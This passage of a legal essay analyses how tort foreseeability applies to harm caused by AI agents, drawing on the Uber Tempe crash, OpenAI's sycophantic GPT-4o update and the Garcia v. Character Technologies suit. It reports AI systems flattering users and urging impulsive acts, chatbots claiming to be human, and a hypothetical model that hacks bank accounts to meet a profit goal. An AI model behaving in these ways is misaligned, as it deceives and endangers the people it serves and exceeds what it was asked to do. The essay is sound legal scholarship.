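# Foreseeability in liability for AI agents: programmed harms, emergent behaviour and misuse

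## How tort law uses foreseeability, and why AI agents test it

Foreseeability is a test that courts use to help decide who must pay for an accident. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Courts apply the test mainly in negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The test has become contentious for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over several steps with little human supervision, because the companies that build agents can often truthfully say that nobody predicted what an agent did.

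*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs the devices in someone's home, including an electric stove. One night, while the resident is asleep, the agent turns the stove on. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose no programmer instructed the agent to heat the stove at night and the resident never asked it to. The resident cannot sue the agent, which owns nothing and has no legal personality, so the claim would be against the company that trained the model or the company that sold the service. Each will argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what happened. If the court accepts that the harm was unforeseeable, the negligence claim fails.

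### What a plaintiff has to prove

American tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so there are some fifty versions of it, which are broadly similar. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract. This duty applies to AI developers, although in 2024 there was little if any case law on companies that make general-purpose models.

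A plaintiff in a negligence case must establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury. Factual causation means, roughly, that the harm would not have happened but for what the defendant did. That test alone picks out far too many causes. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed AI*, gives the example of a factory that has for years tested matches in a fireproof room full of inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in, someone strikes a match, and the factory explodes. The explosion required both the match and the leak, yet most people would blame the leak. Lawyers call this choice among factual causes proximate causation, and foreseeability is the main tool for making it.

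In early English law, according to Abungu, a wrongdoer paid for the direct consequences of an act whether or not anyone could have expected them. Foreseeability took hold in the nineteenth century, as industry brought new kinds of accident and judges looked for a way to limit who paid for them. The reason for the limit is that people cannot take precautions against a danger they have no reason to suspect, and making them pay for it would not make anyone more careful.

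### Foreseeability at the stages of duty, breach and proximate cause

The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the injured person. The judge decides whether it exists, as a question of law, so a developer that wins on duty does not have to persuade a jury. In most states foreseeability is one of the main factors in that decision, though a few, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider it at this stage.

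Foreseeability can help plaintiffs as well as hurt them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car maker could owe a duty to people who had not bought from it directly, because a carelessly built car would almost inevitably injure somebody. People harmed by AI agents will often also have no contract with the company that trained the model.

Much depends on how the judge frames the question. Most judges would agree that the developer of an agent that controls kitchen appliances should think about people asleep in the house. But if the question is whether the developer of a general-purpose model could have anticipated a fire in one particular kitchen, caused through a home-automation service that somebody else built, a judge might well say no, and the case would end there. Abungu regards duty as the stage most in need of reform for this kind of reason.

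Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, and in the United States the jury usually decides whether it occurred. Jurors weigh how likely an injury was, how bad it might have been and what precautions were available, which some courts express as a formula. They do not need to find that anyone could have predicted the exact injury. In an example Abungu takes from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

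Jurors are also supposed to judge the conduct as of when it happened, ignoring anything learned from the accident. They may consider both what the defendant actually knew and constructive knowledge, which is what the defendant should have known because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. In the stove example, the parties would argue at this stage about whether a careful company would have tested how its agent handled appliances that produce heat, or made the agent ask before switching one on.

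Proximate cause requires the harm to be closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct careless. In 1983 a Connecticut court asked whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". The jury normally decides this question too, and it can consider how unusual the sequence of events was, but an unusual sequence is not automatically a defence. In a 1938 New York case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

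A claim can still fail at this point because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. It can also fail because of a superseding cause, a later event or act that ends the first wrongdoer's responsibility. Burns are a predictable result of leaving a stove unattended, so the claim of the resident in Abungu's example probably wouldn't fail on type of injury. If the agent had instead overloaded the wiring and cut the power to a neighbour's medical equipment, the developer would have more room to argue that the harm was too unexpected.

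### *Palsgraf* and the question of who decides

The best-known American dispute over foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. A railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty, because a person owes care only to those within the foreseeable zone of danger and nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger someone standing where Palsgraf was. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that whether an injury is too remote is a question of proximate cause, which the jury should settle with an eye to fairness. He acknowledged that courts stop tracing consequences at some point "because of convenience, of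 public policy, of a rough sense of justice".

If the developer of an AI agent is sued, a judge following Cardozo's approach can dismiss the case early, possibly before the plaintiff has obtained the company's test records. On Andrews's approach, the jury hears what the company tested, what it found and what it skipped. An advantage of having judges rule on duty is that other companies learn whether they owe one too, whereas two juries can disagree about much the same accident. Policy plays a part in both approaches. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and observe that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because liability strikes them as unfair. Karnow had likewise complained in 1996 that what one judge finds unforeseeable, another finds perfectly predictable.

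### Product liability and strict liability

Someone hurt by a product may also sue under product liability, the rules for those who make and sell goods, by pointing to a defect in the product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose wire in a stove when it leaves the factory. A design defect makes every copy unreasonably unsafe, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as partly strict and partly close to negligence, in a mixture that varies from state to state, though people often call it strict. In 2024 they wrote that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. Abungu finds courts and policymakers increasingly open to treating AI systems as products, and cites a May 2025 ruling by a federal court in Florida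 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a chatbot company. Abungu thinks foreseeability matters less to the structure of a product claim than to negligence, though lawyers who attack a design still tend to argue about the dangers its designer could have anticipated.

Strict liability in the full sense is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The traditional examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it causes even after taking "the utmost care". To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing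 and releasing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify. They also warn that courts rarely recognise new abnormally dangerous activities, and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. A plaintiff who did succeed would not need to show what a careful developer would have done, but would still have to prove that the agent in fact caused the harm.

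### What makes agents hard to predict

Programmers of conventional software write down what it should do, and after an accident an expert can often find the line of code responsible. AI agents run on neural networks, which acquire their behaviour in training. The developer chooses the data, objective and architecture, but nobody dictates step by step how the network will respond. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, compares this process to coaching. The result is often emergent behaviour, which arises from training or interaction without anyone having specified it.

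Some unforeseen behaviour is welcome. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) describes C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. In a large study of breast cancer, C-Path showed that the tissue around the tumour was a better guide to a patient's prognosis than the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Developers have a commercial reason to build systems that find answers people would miss. Scherer points out that they may intend unforeseen behaviour in general without intending any one instance of it.

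Agents add several difficulties. The user sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, so individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. Agents can also use tools to browse the web, run code and operate other software, and some can create further agents to handle parts of a job. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only if a person acts on it, but an agent with access to a stove or a payment account can do the damage itself, without a person in between who might notice the mistake.

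There are also many parties between the start of the chain and the victim. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into a service, and the user gives it tasks. Other firms may have retrained the model or supplied its tools, and the agent will encounter websites and other agents that none of these parties chose. Each party can say that someone else was better placed to prevent the harm. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that this spread of causation across many people is the main problem for tort law, and that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" can mislead people judging whether existing liability rules are adequate.

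An accident can be foreseeable even if nobody can explain it afterwards. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, notes that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its makers are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong, which is a serious obstacle to proof. But the makers knew before the car went on the road that self-driving cars sometimes hit pedestrians. Legal writing on the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its output, has sometimes treated the lack of an explanation as a lack of foreseeability.

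### The older view that autonomy defeats foreseeability

Lawyers were thinking about agents long before language models existed. In a 1996 article, Karnow imagines an air traffic control system named Alef, made up of thousands of programs on aircraft, in control towers and in satellites. Manufacturers write some of the programs, pilots write others, and Alef generates more. It solves new problems by analogy with old ones, and eventually it uses a bad analogy. For example, it might detect that collision warnings sound long before any collision is near and start routing aircraft too close to obstacles.

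Engineers could forbid each such error once they knew of it, but they would not know in advance. Karnow thought that enough blanket prohibitions to prevent every error would make the system useless. A court also could not identify one responsible program or programmer among the many, changing ones involved. Karnow concluded that courts should treat Alef's misjudgements as superseding causes, like unexpected fog or storms. Under Karnow's proposal, a "Turing Registry" would certify agents, charge their developers a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence, and compensate anyone harmed by a certified agent, without inquiring into fault or proximate cause.

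Later writers reached similar conclusions about machine learning. Scherer suggested that a learning system's experiences after it leaves its designers "could be viewed as a superseding cause", since the designers cannot control or predict them. Scherer meant this more as a warning than a recommendation, and worried that victims might be unable to get compensation. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, judged that negligence and strict liability were both probably insufficient to hold companies liable for the autonomous robots they sell or use.

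Bathaee (2018) put this most bluntly in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. Bathaee reasoned that if the creator of a system cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either, and proximate cause becomes "an arbitrary cutoff for liability". Bathaee also opposed strict liability, because it too assumes that developers can predict injuries well enough to prevent them or insure against them. Some lists of these writers, including Abungu's, wrongly include Kowert, who set out the superseding-cause argument in order to reject it and predicted that courts would seldom let developers escape liability that way.

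The older view accounts for how little a designer may know about a particular failure, but it had gaps from the start. Karnow states the legal rule as one about the *type* of harm, then relies on the fact that Alef's *specific* misjudgements are unforeseeable. Anyone who builds an air traffic control system can foresee that its errors may bring aircraft too close together. The registry proposal also depends on this general kind of foreseeability, since an insurer can set a premium only if it can estimate the risk in general terms.

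Bathaee's argument moves too quickly from what a creator did foresee to what a reasonable creator would have foreseen. A company that never tested its agent with kitchen appliances may be sincere in saying that the fire surprised it, even if a reasonable company would have foreseen it. Later sections test whether the older view still holds for some of what present-day agents do, using court decisions, safety test results and an actual incident.

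### Programmed harm, emergent behaviour and misuse

The answer is unlikely to be the same for every accident, so it helps to sort accidents by where the harmful behaviour came from. The categories below are for analysis and are not legal rules.

Programmed harm follows directly from code, training goals or design features that the developer chose. Bathaee's account of *United States v. Coscia*, a criminal case over computerised trading that reached a federal appeals court in 2017, gives an example. The programs' designer testified that the trader, Michael Coscia, had asked for them to act "like a decoy". They placed large orders designed to avoid being filled, to provoke a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The prosecution had to prove intent, which is more than foreseeability, but the case is a very clear example of programmed harm because nobody involved could say that the software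 had surprised them.

Emergent behaviour is conduct that nobody specified. In a hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a general-purpose model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Some emergent behaviour involves instruction override, in which an agent departs from its instructions, either on its own or because outside text has overridden them.

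Misuse is use outside the intended purpose, and the legal question is whether the developer should have expected it. The same article describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful system without checking how people might abuse it. A criminal then uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. People who misuse a system need not be criminals. In one of Kowert's examples, a driver swerves towards a self-driving car for fun, to see what it will do, and makes it hit a third car.

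Real cases will not always fit a single category. Bathaee describes an imaginary trading system whose designer gives it a Twitter account and the goal of making a profit. The system learns to repost news around the time of its trades, and then the price of a share collapses. The designer chose the goal and the access but not the tactic, so the harm is partly programmed and partly emergent. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, instead separates misuse, malfunction and "alignment failures", in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. She thinks that only alignment failures seriously challenge the foreseeability test.

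### What it would mean to widen foreseeability

Proposals to widen foreseeability differ in which part of the law they would change. Some would have courts describe the harm more generally. The kitchen fire was foreseeable if described as "an agent with control of a stove starts a fire", but not if the description includes the hour, the burner and the faulty inference that led the agent to switch it on. Lior favours the general description for alignment failures, because AI companies know that such failures happen and sell the technology anyway. This approach would affect duty and proximate cause, and it needs a limit on how general the description can be. If "an agent does some harm" is specific enough, every accident is foreseeable and the test no longer distinguishes between cases.

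Another approach is for courts to enforce constructive knowledge strictly, treating developers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. That testing would include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its faults. Rane argues that the foreseeability of AI harms depends largely on how diligently developers have looked for them, and that developers currently have little incentive to look. This approach would mainly affect breach, and the parties would argue about how much testing is reasonable and what it could have found.

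The remaining approach is to let fewer later acts end a developer's responsibility. After a model's release, an injury may also involve a careless deployer, a thief, or a stranger who plants misleading text where an agent will read it. Kowert found that most courts had already stopped treating such intervening acts as a special category and asked only whether they were foreseeable. Under that test, many of these acts would not end the developer's responsibility. Foreseeability would not settle every case, because courts have sometimes protected manufacturers, particularly gun makers, from liability for misuse they could foresee, partly on the view that such liability would be bad for society.

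## Harms that follow from what the developer built or trained

A plaintiff does not need a wider test of foreseeability for programmed harm, because the company can hardly claim that it did not know what was in its own product. The dispute is then mostly about whether a careful company would have chosen differently. However, a company can know its design without fully knowing the effects, and this gap grows as more of a system's behaviour comes from training.

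### An omission in the code

In March 2018 a modified Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The technology is old now, but few accidents have such a full public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

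The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go from its label and its earlier positions. Uber's engineers had not given the software any way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. The software labelled the woman a vehicle, then "other", and then switched labels several more times, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. After each switch it had no record of her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

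The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had set it to delay emergency braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, and by then it could not. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

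Uber would have found it very difficult to call this kind of accident unforeseeable, even if nobody there had predicted the odd sequence of labels. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the block, and the company trained them to deal with jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk".

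Uber would have had a better argument that the operator's conduct was a superseding cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. However, Uber's design relied on the operator as the safeguard, and the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the videos of them at work. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A company that relies on operators to stay alert should expect a typical lapse. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross, possibly under the influence of drugs. A jury could not have relied on these conclusions, because federal law bars the use of NTSB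 accident reports in civil suits for damages. A plaintiff would have had to prove the same facts from Uber's records and witnesses.

### A training goal that rewards the conduct

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

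OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, the developer scores them against several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

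Nobody at OpenAI told the model to flatter people, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. But OpenAI rewarded the model for approval, and flattery is a well-known way to get it. A shop that paid its staff by customer ratings could expect some of them to tell customers what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI also had some warning. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of the tests required before release measured it. Some expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. The formal tests and a small user trial looked good, and OpenAI launched the new version because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

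Suppose someone had been injured that week while carrying out a reckless plan that ChatGPT had encouraged. The plaintiff would probably have had little trouble showing that this type of harm was foreseeable, given the company's own list of effects. On breach, the jury would have weighed the good test results against the testers' doubts and the small burden of waiting. Factual causation might have been harder still, because the plaintiff would have needed to show that the previous version of the model would have answered differently.

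### A product feature kept despite a known risk

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became strongly attached to chatbots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone, and his mental health declined. He killed himself in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

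In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the most important ruling in the case, its *Order* (2025) on which claims could go ahead. At that stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so it made no findings about what had happened. Garcia alleged that the company had given its chatbots human mannerisms, such as stuttering and an ellipsis that imitated typing, and that many of them insisted they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages, and until August 2024 its rating made it available to children of twelve.

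She also alleged that the risk was known before the company existed. The founders had developed the language model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" that such models produce. The founders left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

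The court allowed nearly all of Garcia's claims to proceed, including those for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. It also allowed claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had aided and abetted Character Technologies. It dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress on the merits.

On product liability, the court distinguished the app's design from the content of the conversations. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and have refused to hold video game makers strictly liable for ideas that allegedly inspired a player to violence. The court therefore treated Character.AI as a product only "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. It reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning is generous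 to plaintiffs, who could trace almost any damaging conversation to some feature of the app. The distinction would probably matter less if an agent caused harm by turning on a stove, because heat is not an idea or an expression.

The court considered foreseeability when deciding whether the defendants owed a duty. Florida law normally requires someone to prevent another person's suicide only if they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia's lawyers cited no authority for treating control over an app as enough. The court instead relied on a 1992 decision of Florida's highest court, under which a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and they are in a position to control the risk. Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers were enough for the court to find a duty. The court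 described the risk in general terms, as reformers want courts to do in AI cases, and did not ask whether anyone could have predicted what would happen to this particular boy. It took this approach from ordinary Florida law.

The Tech Justice Law Project, which spoke for Garcia's side, described the core issue in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) as a defective product that "results in foreseeable harms to young people". The court had decided only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue. A more sceptical commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) nonetheless cites the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the focus on design they had already applied to social media.

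In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection, which its chief executive attributed to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The next month the bankruptcy court approved bidding procedures for a sale of the company's assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction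 Notice* (2026). Because no jury heard the case, the 2025 ruling is one trial court's view of a set of allegations, and nobody has tested whether Garcia could have proved them.

### Proving what the company actually knew

Constructive knowledge is enough for a negligence claim, but proof that the company actually knew of a danger makes it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Some other claims require actual knowledge, including aiding and abetting, which is why the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to consider what Google knew.

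The court took its standard from cases about banks and fraud. A bank that ignores "red flags", such as unusual activity on a customer's account, does not have actual knowledge of the fraud, even if it was reckless not to find out. In a case against Wells Fargo, by contrast, an appeals court held that a jury could infer actual knowledge because the bank's own investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something was unusual. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had likewise studied the dangers of its models and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects, and the court found this sufficient. At trial, Google could have replied that those reports concerned LaMDA and not Character.AI. It already disputed that the app contained any of its proprietary technology.

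Test results can be stronger evidence than a general warning, especially if they measure the behaviour that caused the harm and reached the person who approved the launch. The remarks of OpenAI's testers are weaker evidence than such results. They showed that something was wrong with the update, but some testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

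Earlier complaints and accidents are useful partly because their dates help show what a developer knew at the time of an injury. OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it knew that the model was misbehaving. Someone injured on the Monday could have pointed to what OpenAI had learned by then, while someone injured on the Friday would have had to rely on what it knew before the launch. OpenAI would have answered the Monday claim by saying that it was already withdrawing the update. Training material can also show what a developer knew, as it does in Uber's case, because Uber prepared its operators for jaywalkers.

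### Where "programmed" stops

Even the Tempe crash resulted only partly from written rules. Developers chose to make the software discard earlier positions, but nobody decided that it should mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB noted that developers of self-driving systems rely on machine learning and should expect errors. A lawyer for the family would have concentrated on the design decisions, and a lawyer for Uber on the classification errors.

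The ChatGPT update shows the difficulty more clearly, because one accurate description makes the behaviour look foreseeable and another makes it look unforeseeable. A plaintiff could say that OpenAI rewarded its model for pleasing people and got a model that pleased them too much. OpenAI could say that nobody wanted the behaviour, that it emerged from a combination of changes that looked harmless separately, and that the formal tests did not reveal it.

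Plaintiffs usually have good reason to prefer the first description. It lets them point to a decision that identifiable people made on a known date, probably with documents, and to an obvious alternative, such as leaving the signal out or giving it less weight. In a product liability case, it also keeps the focus on design rather than the system's words, as the ruling in *Garcia* requires. Defendants prefer to talk about emergence because it shifts the argument to what anyone could have anticipated, and there they can rely on the older view that a learning system's autonomy defeats foreseeability.

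These preferences can reverse. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) explains that courts and lawyers usually treat harmful outputs that stem from training as design defects, which are assessed by weighing risks against benefits, much as in negligence. He argues that poor training data could instead be treated like a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict. On that theory, a plaintiff might willingly agree that OpenAI did not intend the model to be sycophantic. However, every copy of the model had the same fault, which normally indicates a design defect.

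Companies also have reason to be careful about describing a chatbot's output as emergent. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment protected their chatbots' output as speech. The court was "not prepared" to accept this at such an early stage of the case. It drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case, about whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system. The more a company insists that nobody chose the words, the weaker its claim that they are speech, even if it relies, as these defendants did, on its users' right to receive them.

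Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that it is often impossible in practice to say which parts of a result came from the human and which from the machine. They describe modern agents as stochastic, dynamic and adaptive, meaning that their behaviour is partly random, develops through interaction with the user and changes with the context. They conclude that tort law should replace inquiries into the origin of a harm with strict or no-fault schemes for businesses and particular sectors.

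Their description fits a long collaboration between a user and an agent better than it fits many claims against a developer. It would be enough for a plaintiff suing OpenAI to show that a careless choice in training made the harmful kind of answer more likely and that the injury would not have happened without that choice. The plaintiff would not have to trace each sentence to its source. Herbosch emphasises that developers control many such choices, including the data, the amount of training, the safeguards and, to some extent, how explainable the system is.

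Foreseeability depends more on what the developer's choice tends to produce than on whether anyone specified the result. If developers know that a certain kind of reward tends to produce flattery, the ordinary test covers harm from flattery, even though the model learned it. The test is harder to apply to van der Merwe and colleagues' example of the model that hacks into bank accounts, because the developer chose neither the goal nor the method, and a plaintiff would struggle to find one training decision that made the theft likely.

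## Unprogrammed behaviour: asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable

When nobody chose the harmful behaviour and no particular training decision made it likely, the plaintiff and the developer have to argue about whether the harm was foreseeable. The result often depends on whether the court decides that the exact sequence of events had to be foreseeable, which is almost always new, or only the kind of harm, which is usually familiar. Judges disagreed about this long before AI, often in cases about fire.

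### The burning rat and the exploding lamp

In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (Mississippi, 1949), an employee was cleaning machinery with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room that also contained a gas heater with a pilot light, according to Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case*. A gasoline-soaked rat ran from under the machinery towards the heater and apparently caught fire, and the explosion killed the employee. His family won at trial. Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* recounts that the employer appealed, arguing that nobody could have foreseen this manner of ignition. The Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the verdict.

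Gasoline should not be used beside an open flame because it may catch fire. That is what happened, even though the employer was right that the rat's part in it was unforeseeable. Eleven years earlier, in *Gulf Refining Co. v. Williams*, the same court had considered a gasoline drum in poor repair. It noted that Mississippi law had already rejected the defence that an injury was rare or had never happened before, and it asked what a prudent person should have anticipated. On that reasoning, a developer whose agent fails in a new way cannot use novelty alone as a defence.

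A British case sets out the argument more fully. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent and explored the hole. After they had climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it in. Paraffin leaked from the lamp, vaporised and exploded. The boy fell into the manhole and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode.

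The Scottish courts ruled against the boy. They accepted that the workmen should have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, but they regarded the explosion as a different sort of event. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 note in the Sydney Law Review, reports that in the final appeal the boy's counsel described the accident as an injury from the lamp, a known source of danger. The Post Office's counsel described it as a thirty-foot flame, different in kind from anything one would expect of a small naked flame.

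In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), all five judges in the House of Lords preferred the boy's description. Lord Reid said the cause was a known danger, the lamp, which had "behaved in an unpredictable way". Lord Guest thought the explosion was just one way paraffin could burn someone. Lord Jenkins pointed out the odd result that, on the lower courts' view, a boy who spilled burning paraffin on his clothes could recover damages but a boy whose lamp exploded in his face could not.

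Lord Reid's phrase would fit many accidents involving AI agents. When an agent turns on a stove at night, the stove is the known source of danger, and the agent's faulty inference corresponds to the vapour. But *Hughes* also limits liability. Lord Pearce warned against "too great precision" but accepted that a defendant is not liable for an accident of a different type from any it could have foreseen. Lord Reid discussed an earlier case in which a spilled tea urn scalded several children. He said that if a falling ceiling had upset the urn, the people in charge would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children away.

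Judges can also disagree about what counts as a different kind of harm. In an English case of 1964, a factory worker knocked a lid into a cauldron of very hot liquid. Moisture in the lid turned to steam, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing some distance away. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the injured man lost. It is hard to see why, when *Hughes* had treated a fire and an explosion as the same kind. Under *Hughes*, judges ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, but they still have to decide where one kind stops and another begins.

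### How American courts frame the question of duty

In many American states, the argument over how to describe the harm begins when the judge decides on duty, before any jury hears the case. Abungu relies on Jonathan Cardi's 2011 survey of every US jurisdiction. Cardi found that very few courts decided duty without considering foreseeability, and that many courts called it the most important factor. The courts disagreed about what has to be foreseeable. Nearly equal numbers named the harm, named the harm to this plaintiff, named the risk, or referred only to foreseeability in general.

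The courts also differed in how specifically they described the harm. Most looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others said they asked only whether the defendant's conduct had created a class of risk that included the injury, but they had to examine the facts to decide this, so their analysis often became specific too. Only a handful consistently asked about a general range of harm and left the plaintiff's own injury to the proximate cause stage. Abungu thinks little has changed since 2011, although New Mexico and Kentucky no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty.

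Abungu sorts the states into three groups. Courts in Oregon and similar states in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the successor to the summary that courts use for abnormally dangerous activities. They also presume a duty, but a defendant can defeat it with strong reasons of policy or principle. Courts in states such as New York examine the facts closely, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. The grouping is only a rough guide to any one state, because Abungu also cites two lower-court New York decisions among those that leave foreseeability out of the duty question.

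The fact-specific approach is the hardest on plaintiffs. They need detailed evidence of foreseeability early on, and a judge who finds it too thin can grant summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial. According to Abungu, Kentucky changed its law mainly because its judges had been doing this too often. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, also object that a judge who decides duty on the peculiar facts of one accident gives other people no rule to follow and takes over the jury's job.

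Abungu gives no example of a real AI case that failed this way. The negligence claim in *Garcia* survived this stage, but under Florida law. That ruling would not bind a New York judge, who might ask whether anyone could have foreseen this user's reaction to this chatbot.

### Abungu's argument from developers' choices

Abungu argues that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems result from developers' decisions, while Bathaee and other writers treat them as facts that the law has to work around. Abungu borrows the idea from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar, who write about how courts should examine technical design. In computer science, abstraction means specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. The engineer of a coffee machine, for example, treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and does not consider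 where the water and beans come from. By drawing the boundary there, the engineer also implies which problems are somebody else's.

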